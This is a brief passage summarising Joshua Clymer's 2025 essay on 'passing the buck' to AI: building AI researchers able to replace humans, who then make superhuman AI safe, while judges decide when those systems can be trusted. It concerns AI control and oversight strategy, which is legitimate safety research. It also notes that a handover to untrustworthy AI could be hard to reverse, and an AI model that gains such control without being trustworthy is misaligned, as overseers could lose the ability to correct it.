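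Joshua Clymer's 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* proposes that human researchers aim only to build AI researchers that can safely replace them, and leave those systems to work out how to make AI far more capable than humans safe. This makes the judges' task easier because they can compare the AI researchers with human experts whose work they already know. The judges would still have to decide when the systems were trustworthy enough to take over, and a mistake at that point could be hard to reverse.
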